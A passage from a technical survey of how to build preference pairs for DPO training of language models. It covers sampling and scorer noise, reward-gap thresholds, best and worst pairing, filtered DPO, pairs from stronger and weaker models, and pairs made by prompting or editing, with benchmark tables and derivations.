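| 4 | $2.06s$ | 0.62 |
| 8 | $2.85s$ | 0.85 |
| 16 | $3.53s$ | 1.06 |
| 200 | $5.49s$ | 1.65 |

Going from two samples to four almost doubles the distance, but going from eight to 16 increases it by only a quarter. If $s$ is small, even 200 samples give a pair less than two points apart.

These figures assume a perfect scorer. A real one makes errors, and the response with the highest score is often one whose score is too high. If the errors also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $c$, the real difference between the selected responses is on average

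$$\text{real gap} = \text{gap in scores} \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + c^2}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $c = 0.6$, only a fifth of the gap in scores is real.

| Samples | Gap in scores | Real gap | Chance that the chosen response is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 8 | 1.91 | 0.38 | 83% |
| 16 | 2.37 | 0.47 | 89% |

Extra samples therefore make the labels more reliable even when the spread is narrow, although the scores greatly exaggerate the difference in quality. With a wider spread of $s = 1$ and the same scorer, about three quarters of the score gap would reflect a real difference in quality.

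The calculation covers only random errors. If the scorer favours long responses, extra samples make the problem worse, because they give it more chances to pair a very long response with a very short one.

Since the spread differs between prompts, a developer can also vary the number of samples for each. *BEACON* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with three responses to a prompt and uses their rewards to decide whether to draw another, up to 16. The procedure then pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

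### How far one round of DPO can go

The spread also limits how much the trained policy can improve. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns when the chosen response is the best of $n$. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are worse than a given response. That response is the best of $n$ only if the other $n-1$ samples are all worse, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. If the rejected response is a fresh sample, and no single response is very probable, their formula for the learned reward reduces to

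$$r = (n-1)\log u + \text{constant}$$

The reward depends on a response's rank among the policy's responses, not on how much the responses differ in quality. A response at the 90th percentile scores 0.59 above the median one when $n$ is 2 and 8.8 above it when $n$ is 16, even if a reader could hardly tell the two apart. Best-and-worst pairs have no such exact formula, because both responses come from the same $n$ samples, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned rewards approach a similar formula as $n$ grows.

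A theorem by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, turns this into a limit on DPO. With $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the probabilities that a response turns up as the chosen or the rejected one, and assuming that the two are independent, they show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

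When the best of $n$ samples is paired with a fresh sample, the ratio is proportional to $u^{n-1}$, so $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,u^{(n-1)/\beta}$. By this calculation, which is in neither paper, the ideal trained policy writes responses like the best of $1 + (n-1)/\beta$ samples from the original policy. With $n = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is the best of 11, which is on average $1.59s$ better than a single sample. With $n = 16$ and the same $\beta$, it is the best of 151, which is about $2.65s$ better.

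If $s$ is 0.3, those gains are about 0.5 and 0.8 points on the 7-point scale. Real training gains less because the scorer makes mistakes and training stops early. A policy whose responses are all mediocre will not become excellent in one round, however the developer picks the pairs, but the developer can repeat the procedure with the improved policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies an online version of DPO in which the current policy generates new candidates at every training step.

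Pukdee and colleagues also find that when $n$ is large, the chosen responses all come from the top of the distribution, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses and the reward model learns less about how to order them. They recommend a large $n$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the bottleneck. Their analysis assumes a judge who always finds the best response, so it doesn't account for how extra samples help a noisy scorer.

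### Keeping only pairs with a large gap

A disadvantage of taking one pair per prompt is that a prompt with nearly identical responses counts as much as one with very different responses. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, instead set a minimum reward gap and kept every pair that exceeded it. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, giving 120 possible pairs, from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that is now old and weak. A reward model scored the responses, and the logistic function converted each score difference to a number between 0 and 1. They tried thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 for this number, which correspond to score differences of about 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2.

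The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness conversations and from WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers. For WebGPT, Khaki and colleagues also tried a weaker reward model, trained on far fewer comparisons.

| Prompts and reward model | Threshold | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |
| Anthropic | 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
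| Anthropic | 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| WebGPT | 0.80 | 70,510 | 5.20 | 67.6% |
| WebGPT | 0.85 | 33,755 | 5.35 | 74.9% |
| WebGPT | 0.90 | 12,611 | 5.35 | 71.9% |
| WebGPT, weaker reward model | 0.80 | 29,698 | 5.31 | 72.9% |
| WebGPT, weaker reward model | 0.85 | 11,458 | 5.24 | 72.3% |
| WebGPT, weaker reward model | 0.90 | 3,449 | 5.13 | 68.9% |

The starting model scored 5.12 on MT-Bench and 60.2% on AlpacaEval. A threshold that is too high leaves too few pairs, as in the last row. Khaki and colleagues argue that a threshold that is too low makes training harder by including pairs whose responses are similar in quality. The drop from 74.9% to 67.6% on WebGPT fits this, but on the Anthropic prompts the lowest threshold gave the best AlpacaEval result and the worst MT-Bench score. Each AlpacaEval figure has a margin of error of about five points, so most of these differences could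 be due to chance.

The right threshold also depends on the reward model. The weaker model gave most responses similar scores, so a threshold of 0.80 kept about as many pairs as 0.85 did with the stronger model. A developer who copies a threshold from another project may keep ten times too many pairs or almost none. It is safer to check how many pairs each threshold keeps.

On the Anthropic prompts, only 1% to 5% of possible pairs passed, which shows how similar samples from one policy can be. A prompt can contribute dozens of pairs if the scores of its 16 responses vary widely, but none if they are all about the same. Dropping pairs with similar scores avoids nearly random labels, but the policy then trains mostly on prompts where its quality already varies, rather than on those where it is consistently mediocre.

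### Why the lowest-scoring response stops working

Xiao and colleagues tested whether hundreds of samples give the best pairs, as would be expected if more samples widen the gap. They used four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They scored the responses with a reward model called ArmoRM and measured results by the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length. The instruction-tuned Llama model's win rate before DPO was 23.8%. The middle column gives the average position of the lowest response, which comes from the bell curve rather than their paper.

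| Samples per prompt | Lowest response, in standard deviations below the mean | Win rate after DPO on best-and-worst pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.0% |

To find out which response in the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and kept seven: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They built a data set for each of the 21 possible pairs of these positions and trained each of the four models on each data set. They later repeated part of the experiment with 400 responses per prompt, again on the instruction-tuned Llama model.

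| Rejected response | Win rate, highest response chosen | Win rate, response at +2 standard deviations chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| −2 standard deviations | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| −1 standard deviation | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| +1 standard deviation | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| +2 standard deviations | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, but the table is stronger evidence for avoiding the extremes than for that exact position. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so chance can move a win rate by about three points. When the chosen response is the highest, the results for rejected responses from −2 standard deviations up to the mean are too close to tell apart. The win rate drops by more than chance would explain when the rejected response is the lowest (a drop of seven points) or nearly as good as the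 chosen one.

They also tried positions three and four standard deviations below the mean and got results about as bad as with the lowest response. This is weak evidence about those positions, because the lowest of 200 samples from a bell curve is on average only 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to −3 or −4 would usually be the lowest one.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of training with the lowest-scoring response to overfitting. Best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the pairs they tracked, but not the best model. Their mathematical argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and shows that the loss flattens out as the gap between the scores grows. This isn't quite right, because the DPO loss uses the policy's own log ratios, not the reward model's scores. The measured losses support a simpler explanation, in which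 the policy quickly learns to tell an excellent response from a terrible one and then learns little more from the pair. The lowest of 400 responses may also be highly unusual, such as one that repeats the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. The policy almost never writes such a response, so making it rarer does little to improve its usual output.

For developers with fewer samples, Xiao and colleagues suggest pairing the highest-scoring of all $n$ responses, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring of five random responses, as the rejected one. They use the lowest of five to approximate the response at −2 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but they found that a response at −1 works about as well as one at −2. With this rule, the win rates of all four models rose as $n$ went from 5 to 200, except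 for a slight fall at the end for the instruction-tuned Llama.

The gain was small for the extra computing needed to generate 80 times as many responses. Among the 400-sample models trained to prefer the highest-scoring response, Xiao and colleagues' best won 49.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for their own five-sample model and 48.2% for a five-sample model trained by other researchers. The method also needs a reward model that can rank hundreds of similar responses correctly, and they acknowledge that one may not exist for every task.

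### Whether the rejected response matters

Pan and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response largely determines how well DPO works and the rejected response matters much less. For each prompt, they collected responses from several sources rather than a single policy, scored them with a reward model, and sorted five of them into tiers from best to worst. They then fixed one response in each pair, varied the other, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each combination. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%.

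| Chosen and rejected tiers | Open Assistant prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best and low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best and medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best and high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High and worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium and worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low and worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the best chosen response with a low-quality one lowered the score by almost eleven points, compared with three points for replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one.

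Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. When they raised the quality of the chosen responses by two or three points on the reward model's scale and kept the gap about the same, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points. When they kept the same chosen responses and changed only the rejected ones, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8.

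The two papers' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. When Xiao and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, moving the rejected response from −2 standard deviations to the mean lost only one point, as Pan and colleagues would predict. They also found that raising the quality of the chosen response improved results as long as the rejected response was at −2 standard deviations. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response did harm only when it was the lowest of 60 or more. Pan and colleagues' worst tier was the worst of five, so their experiment could not have detected this problem.

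They also differ on pairs of nearly equal quality, but the pairs were of different kinds. The "best" and "high" tiers on UltraFeedback were on average 2.3 points apart on the reward model's scale, and the responses came from different sources, so the model still had a clear difference to learn from. Two responses from the top of one policy's distribution can be much more alike. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that DPO gets little signal from nearly identical responses, and that making the rejected response worse adds little only once the two responses differ enough.

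As further evidence, Pan and colleagues cite Khaki and colleagues' finding that rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst of 16. This holds on AlpacaEval but not on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, random rejection scored 70.0% on the Anthropic prompts and 69.9% on WebGPT, while rejecting the worst scored 72.5% and 69.2%. On MT-Bench, random rejection scored 5.07 and 5.04, below the starting model's 5.12, while rejecting the worst scored 5.34 and 5.24. Khaki and colleagues suggest that random rejection makes training noisy because the rejected response is sometimes a good one.

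The finding about chosen responses is harder to apply when a developer has only one policy. Pan and colleagues could improve the chosen responses by taking them from better sources, and much of the benefit seems to have come from imitating those responses. When they trained on the best responses alone, the model won 35.8% of the time on UltraFeedback, close to the 37.6% for DPO with rejected responses from the model being trained. A developer without a better source can improve the chosen response only by drawing more samples. Under the bell curve, this helps less as the number of samples grows, since the best of 16 is on average $1.77s$ above the mean and the best of 200 is $2.75s$ above it.

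With four to 16 samples per prompt, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest is a sound choice, because the lowest of so few is rarely extreme enough to cause the problem that Xiao and colleagues found. With hundreds of samples, the developer should still use the highest as the preferred response, but take the rejected one from the bottom of a small random group. In both cases, it makes sense to drop prompts whose responses score nearly the same.

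### When the chosen responses are poor

The best of several responses can still be bad, and a pair that was useful at the start of training can become harmful once the policy has improved. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that poor chosen responses harm training more than good rejected responses do. Making one good answer less likely still leaves the policy many other ways to answer well, whereas making a bad response more likely takes probability away from better ones, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one.

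Their method, filtered DPO, removes such pairs during training. Before each pass through the data, the policy writes a new response to every prompt, and a reward model scores it alongside the chosen response. If the new response scores higher, the pair is no longer worth learning from, and the method drops it permanently. The filter compares only responses to the same prompt, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model is enough.

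Morimura and colleagues built a high-quality set of pairs by matching the best of 16 responses to each prompt with a random one of the rest, and a low-quality set by generating only two responses to each prompt. DPO did worse on an even mixture of the two sets than on the high-quality set. Filtered DPO on the mixture matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality set. Reinforcement learning with a reward model did about equally well on the mixture and the high-quality set, perhaps because it uses the old responses only to train the reward model and improves the policy on new ones.

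A second experiment used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. A quarter of the responses were the original ones, and the model itself wrote the rest. Morimura and colleagues treated the original responses as high quality. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model.

| Data | DPO win rate | Filtered DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
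| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger ones. Requiring the new response to win by a margin before dropping a pair generally worsened the results.

Filtering matters most for pairs made from few samples. If a developer picks the best of $n$ responses and then draws one more from the same policy, the new response has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the best so far. Before training starts, a filter with a consistent scorer would drop a third of the pairs made from two samples but only 6% of those made from 16. This may be why filtered DPO also improved results by about 4% on the low-quality set alone, where every pair came from two samples.

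## Making training pairs with a built-in quality difference

Picking the best and worst of many samples helps little when a policy writes nearly the same answer every time. The developer can instead create the difference while generating the responses, by taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, asking one model for a good answer and then a worse one, or pairing a response with a version that a person has corrected. If the method reliably makes one response better, the developer already knows how to label the pair, and nobody has to judge it.

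### A pool of models with GPT-4 as the judge

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an influential early data set, used many models to get responses of varying quality but still relied on a judge to score them. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, answered each of its 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 then read all four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of every score.

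Each set of four responses makes six pairs, for a total of 383,802, but the finished data set has 340,025. If the missing pairs are ties, about 11% of pairs tied, compared with 57% when GPT-3.5 rated pairs of Alpaca-7B responses. Mixing models and averaging four scores probably both reduced ties.

Cui and colleagues also tried to keep style separate from quality. If one model wrote every good response, a policy could learn that model's phrasing instead of what made its answers better. The pool therefore includes several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that similar-sounding responses appear among both the better and the worse responses in the pairs.

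The developers of Zephyr, a 2023 chatbot, used the GPT-4 scores to select chosen and rejected responses, then trained on these pairs with DPO. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) cites the pairs as an early example of DPO on responses from different models. Other developers can reuse such pairs to train a new policy without sampling or labelling anything, but the responses are then off-policy.

### Letting the source supply the label

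*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) built preference pairs without a judge. Geng and colleagues compared their method with that of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers collected responses to about 271,000 prompts from strong models and spent roughly $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. They used the same prompts and the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, which had not yet gone through preference learning. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. Generating responses with a 3-billion-parameter model took about 6% of the original computation.

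The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The starting model scored 57.2.

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Score of the chosen source | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.2, 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
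| Tülu 3's original pairs | Tülu 3's original pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap data sets matched the expensive one. The cheap set's labels assumed that the larger model's response was always better, and GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of them. But relabelling the same responses with GPT-4o did not improve the score, which was 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

These sources were weak on average, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on a test of competition mathematics on which the starting model scored 31.2, so some of the gain there may come from better examples. The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models are clearer evidence that a model can improve by training on responses from weaker models. On grade-school mathematics problems, the chosen source got 66.2% right and the rejected source 39.2%, yet training on their responses raised the accuracy of the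 8-billion-parameter model from 76.0% to 79.8%.

### Why pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model

Responses that improve a model when used in preference pairs can make it worse when used for supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate them. Geng and colleagues removed the responses of stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained two Llama models on the rest. Imitating the chosen responses lowered the smaller model's average score from 57.8 to 54.0 and the larger one's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised the scores to 59.0 and 64.5.

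Geng and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism with a deliberately simple experiment. They treated responses with more bold section headings as better. A Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response on average, and they trained it on responses that all had fewer than it normally wrote.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
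| Prefer 3 headings to 3 | 6.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |

DPO can badly overshoot the examples it trains on. Imitation moved the model toward three headings, but DPO moved it toward ever more headings, and the trained model made nearly every word a heading.

Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy with the lowest DPO loss explains both results. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are now the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker source give a response. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and that the reference model is right 70% of the time, the stronger source 60% and the weaker source 40%. The stronger source is then 1.5 times as likely as the weaker one to give the right answer, and two thirds as likely to give the wrong one. At $\beta = 1$, the policy with the lowest loss therefore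 has 2.25 times the reference model's odds of being right, which raises accuracy from 70% to 84%, whereas perfect imitation of the stronger source would lower it to 60%.

This calculation, which is in neither paper, also shows the risk. If the supposedly stronger source is right 40% of the time on some question and the weaker one 60%, the same formula lowers the policy's chance of being right from 70% to 51%. In both cases, a smaller $\beta$ moves the target further from the starting policy.

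Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on how closely it points along the correct direction. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the alignment of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher with that direction, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of each that point elsewhere. Training on pairs moves the student along the difference between the teachers, and it helps if

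$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. The right side measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so if the errors are random, the right side is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The assumption of random errors is weak, because language models learn from much of the same text and probably share many mistakes.

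A quality difference also doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues built 21 data sets from every pair of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's 5-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses stopped adding much once the model that wrote them was as good as the policy. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen response matters most, but even the pairs with low-quality chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' study doubled their model's win rate on UltraFeedback prompts. Training on two of Geng and colleagues' 21 data sets made the policy worse. Both took the chosen responses from the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was teaching the policy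 to avoid responses better than its own.

Labelling by source can also train a model in the wrong direction on a single quality. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5-billion one, scoring 57.6 for resistance compared with the smaller model's 71.1. Training with the larger model's responses as the chosen ones lowered the policy's own resistance score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may account for much of the drop.

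### Olmo 3: pairs from a 32B and a 0.6B model

*Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a family of open language models, applies the method to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Few other open models did this at the time, so the developers could not assemble a varied pool like the one for UltraFeedback. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The developers filtered the chosen responses for problems such as unsuitable topics, but not the rejected ones, because mistakes in those could make the contrast more useful.

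The table shows the average score over ten benchmarks, and three of the individual scores, for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Average | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following exact instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B before DPO | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
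| After imitating the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitation lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven and lowered three. Unlike with the small Qwen and Llama models, the source of the chosen responses was much better than the policy. *Olmo 3* explains the results with the conjecture that the model had already learned from even better examples in its earlier supervised training. The results still give developers a reason to try DPO on responses that no longer help as examples to imitate.

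After DPO, the developers used reinforcement learning, in which programs checked the answers to mathematics, coding and exact-instruction prompts, and an AI judge scored general chat from 0 to 1. On the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised training alone gave an average score of 70.1. Adding only DPO raised it to 72.7, adding only reinforcement learning raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Although DPO raised the average, it lowered the score for following exact instructions from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning then raised that score to 82.3.

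### Two sources also differ in style

Two models differ in tone, length and formatting as well as in quality, and DPO raises the probability of everything that is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. If one model always supplies the chosen responses and another always supplies the rejected ones, DPO also teaches the first model's style. The UltraFeedback pool reduced this problem because similar styles appeared in both the chosen and the rejected responses.

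Huang and Goyal propose a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is useful, which they call the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log probabilities under the starting model. If two pairs both have a reward margin of 1, but the first has $e_\Delta = 100$ and $p_\Delta = 20$ while the second has $e_\Delta = 500$ and $p_\Delta = 200$, the first pair's DCRM is almost six times as high. Because edit distance counts tokens, DCRM also tends to be higher for short responses.

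They then trained chat models on several kinds of pairs for the same 60,000 prompts. For pairs from one source, they used the best and worst of five samples. For pairs from two sources, they drew one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B, and either used the reward model to choose the better one or always chose Gemma's. The table gives each data set's DCRM in hundred-thousandths and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two of the trained models.

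| Pairs | DCRM, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | DCRM, Llama-3.2-1B | Win rate, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 12.6% | – | 14.2% |
| The policy's own responses | 4.54 | 22.4% | 7.53 | 22.8% |
| Gemma only | 2.87 | 15.9% | 3.15 | 24.6% |
| Mistral only | 1.59 | 15.5% | 1.68 | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model's label | 1.13 | 14.1% | 1.17 | 20.0% |
| Gemma always chosen | 0.43 | 13.3% | 0.44 | 10.3% |

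Always labeling Gemma's response as the better one gave the worst win rate for both models. Huang and Goyal describe the result as worse than no training. Most of their measurements support this, but Llama-2-7B improved slightly on AlpacaEval, and Llama-3.2-1B rose from 10.9% to 14.9% on Arena Hard. The reward model preferred Gemma's response in only about 70% of pairs, so by that measure about 30% of the labels were wrong.

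The trained models also picked up irrelevant habits. For instance, Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and so did models trained to prefer Gemma's responses. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between Llama-2-7B's responses before and after training. After training on the policy's own responses, 30% of these differences were improvements in a quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness, compared with 19% when Gemma's response was always the chosen one.

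Across many data sets, the correlation between DCRM and the improvement in win rate was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. This suggests sampling several responses and keeping the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the largest reward margin. For pairs with one response from Gemma and one from Mistral, this raised the win rates to 16.8% and 24.5%. For pairs of the policy's own responses, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% but left Llama-2-7B's unchanged at 22.4%, perhaps because that model's responses were already very similar. The selection still needs to consider quality as well as distance, since Llama-2-7B's win rate fell to 14.8% when the selection ignored the reward margin.

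In the first comparison, the two-source pairs had one sample from each model, while the single-source pairs were the best and worst of five samples. When Huang and Goyal chose from several samples from both Gemma and Mistral, the two-source pairs did about as well as pairs from Gemma alone. For Llama-3.2-1B, they also matched the policy's own responses. Much of the apparent harm from mixing sources may therefore have come from not selecting among samples.

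It is unclear why labelling by source worked for Geng and colleagues but mostly failed here. One possible reason is that their sources were two sizes of one model, which probably share more of their style than models from different companies do. Another is that many of their benchmarks check for a correct answer, while AlpacaEval and Arena Hard depend on an AI judge's overall preference. Until someone tests these explanations separately, two sizes of the same model are the safer choice for a developer who doesn't want to use a judge.

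### Which rejected responses would be ideal

Some researchers recommend rejected responses that are much worse than the chosen ones, and others recommend pairs with minimal differences. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that the right rejected responses depend on which policy the developer wants. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, at least approximately, and ask which distribution of rejected responses would make DPO produce a given target policy $\pi^*$.

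Their answer follows from Pan and colleagues' formula too. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the source of the chosen responses, the formula becomes $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. Solving for $\pi_l$ gives

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Ideally, the rejected responses are the policy's own, but with a larger share of the kinds the developer wants to make rarer. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are careful and 60% careless, and the developer wants 80% to be careful. At $\beta = 1$, only 10% of the rejected responses should be careful. At $\beta = 0.1$, 36% should be, so the ideal source of rejected responses is only slightly more careless than the policy.

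By this argument, a very weak model is a poor source if it makes mistakes that the policy rarely makes. But the formula describes the end point of training on unlimited data. With a limited number of pairs, the difference between 36% and 40% would be hard to detect, which may be why Geng and colleagues got better results from larger gaps.

Won and colleagues confirmed the result on a small artificial problem in which they knew the target and could sample from the ideal distribution. DPO recovered the target, while the other training objectives they tried did not get as close. A real developer doesn't know the target probabilities, since the purpose of training is to find the target policy. Developers can therefore use the formula as a guide to the kind of mistake that rejected responses should contain, but they can't use it to generate those responses.

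### Pairs made by prompting or editing

A developer can get both responses from the policy itself by using two prompts. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for a response that deserved 10 out of 10 and then for one that deserved a lower score, and treated the first as the chosen response. Having the model score its own samples had worked badly because it gave about 80% of them a 4 out of 5.

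They ran three rounds of preference training with a variant of DPO, each using new responses from the latest policy. The requested score for the rejected response was 3 in the first round and rose in later rounds, so that the pairs became harder to tell apart. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.5% to 23.4%, 24.2% and 25.9% after the successive rounds. The final win rate was 23.7% when the requested score stayed at 3, and 19.7% when the model judged its own samples. Scores on MT-Bench hardly changed.

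The prompts can leave traces in the responses. Some chosen responses opened by announcing a 10-score answer, and Xu and colleagues filtered these out so the policy would not learn to do the same. Asking for better work may also change the quality less than intended, as it did with the legal memos. Xu and colleagues used a reward model to check that requesting a higher score produced better responses on average, but this does not guarantee that the response with the higher requested score is better in every pair.

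They did not test whether the requested flaws resemble the policy's usual ones. A model asked to write a bad answer may add a crude factual error, when its usual mistakes are missing an exception or misreading the question. Training against errors the policy rarely makes then does little, as when the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of hundreds of samples.

Editing avoids this problem if the rejected response is an ordinary sample from the policy and the chosen one is a corrected version of it. The rejected response then contains the policy's real mistakes, and the two differ only where the editor changed something. Huang and Goyal mention earlier methods in which a stronger model makes the corrections, which works only when one is available. Geng and colleagues suggest light human edits as future work. A human edit provides both the better response and the label, but it probably takes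 longer than choosing between two finished responses.

In all these methods, the chosen response can be no better than the best model, prompt or editor available. DPO can make a policy better than the sources of its training responses, but the gain may be small if the policy is already the best model a developer has. Geng and colleagues tested this case by training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the larger model's average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3.

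## Pairs in which both responses are good or both are bad

When a developer's policy is already the best model available, the training pairs have to come from its own responses, and many pairs will contain two responses of similar quality. Suppose a judge scores three pairs on a scale from 1 to 10, giving (9, 8.5), (2, 1.5) and (9, 2). DPO doesn't account for the level of quality or the size of the gap, so it starts by treating all three alike, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Viano and colleagues argue that only a pair like (9, 2) justifies this. It would make more sense to imitate both responses in (9, 8.5) and neither in (2, 1.5).

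How much harm DPO does here depends on the policy's other responses to the prompt. Under the reinforcement learning objective from which DPO derives, the first update makes responses that score above the policy's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the policy averages 6, both responses in a pair scored 9 and 8.5 should become more likely. If it averages 8.75, the 9 should become more likely and the 8.5 less likely, which is what DPO does.

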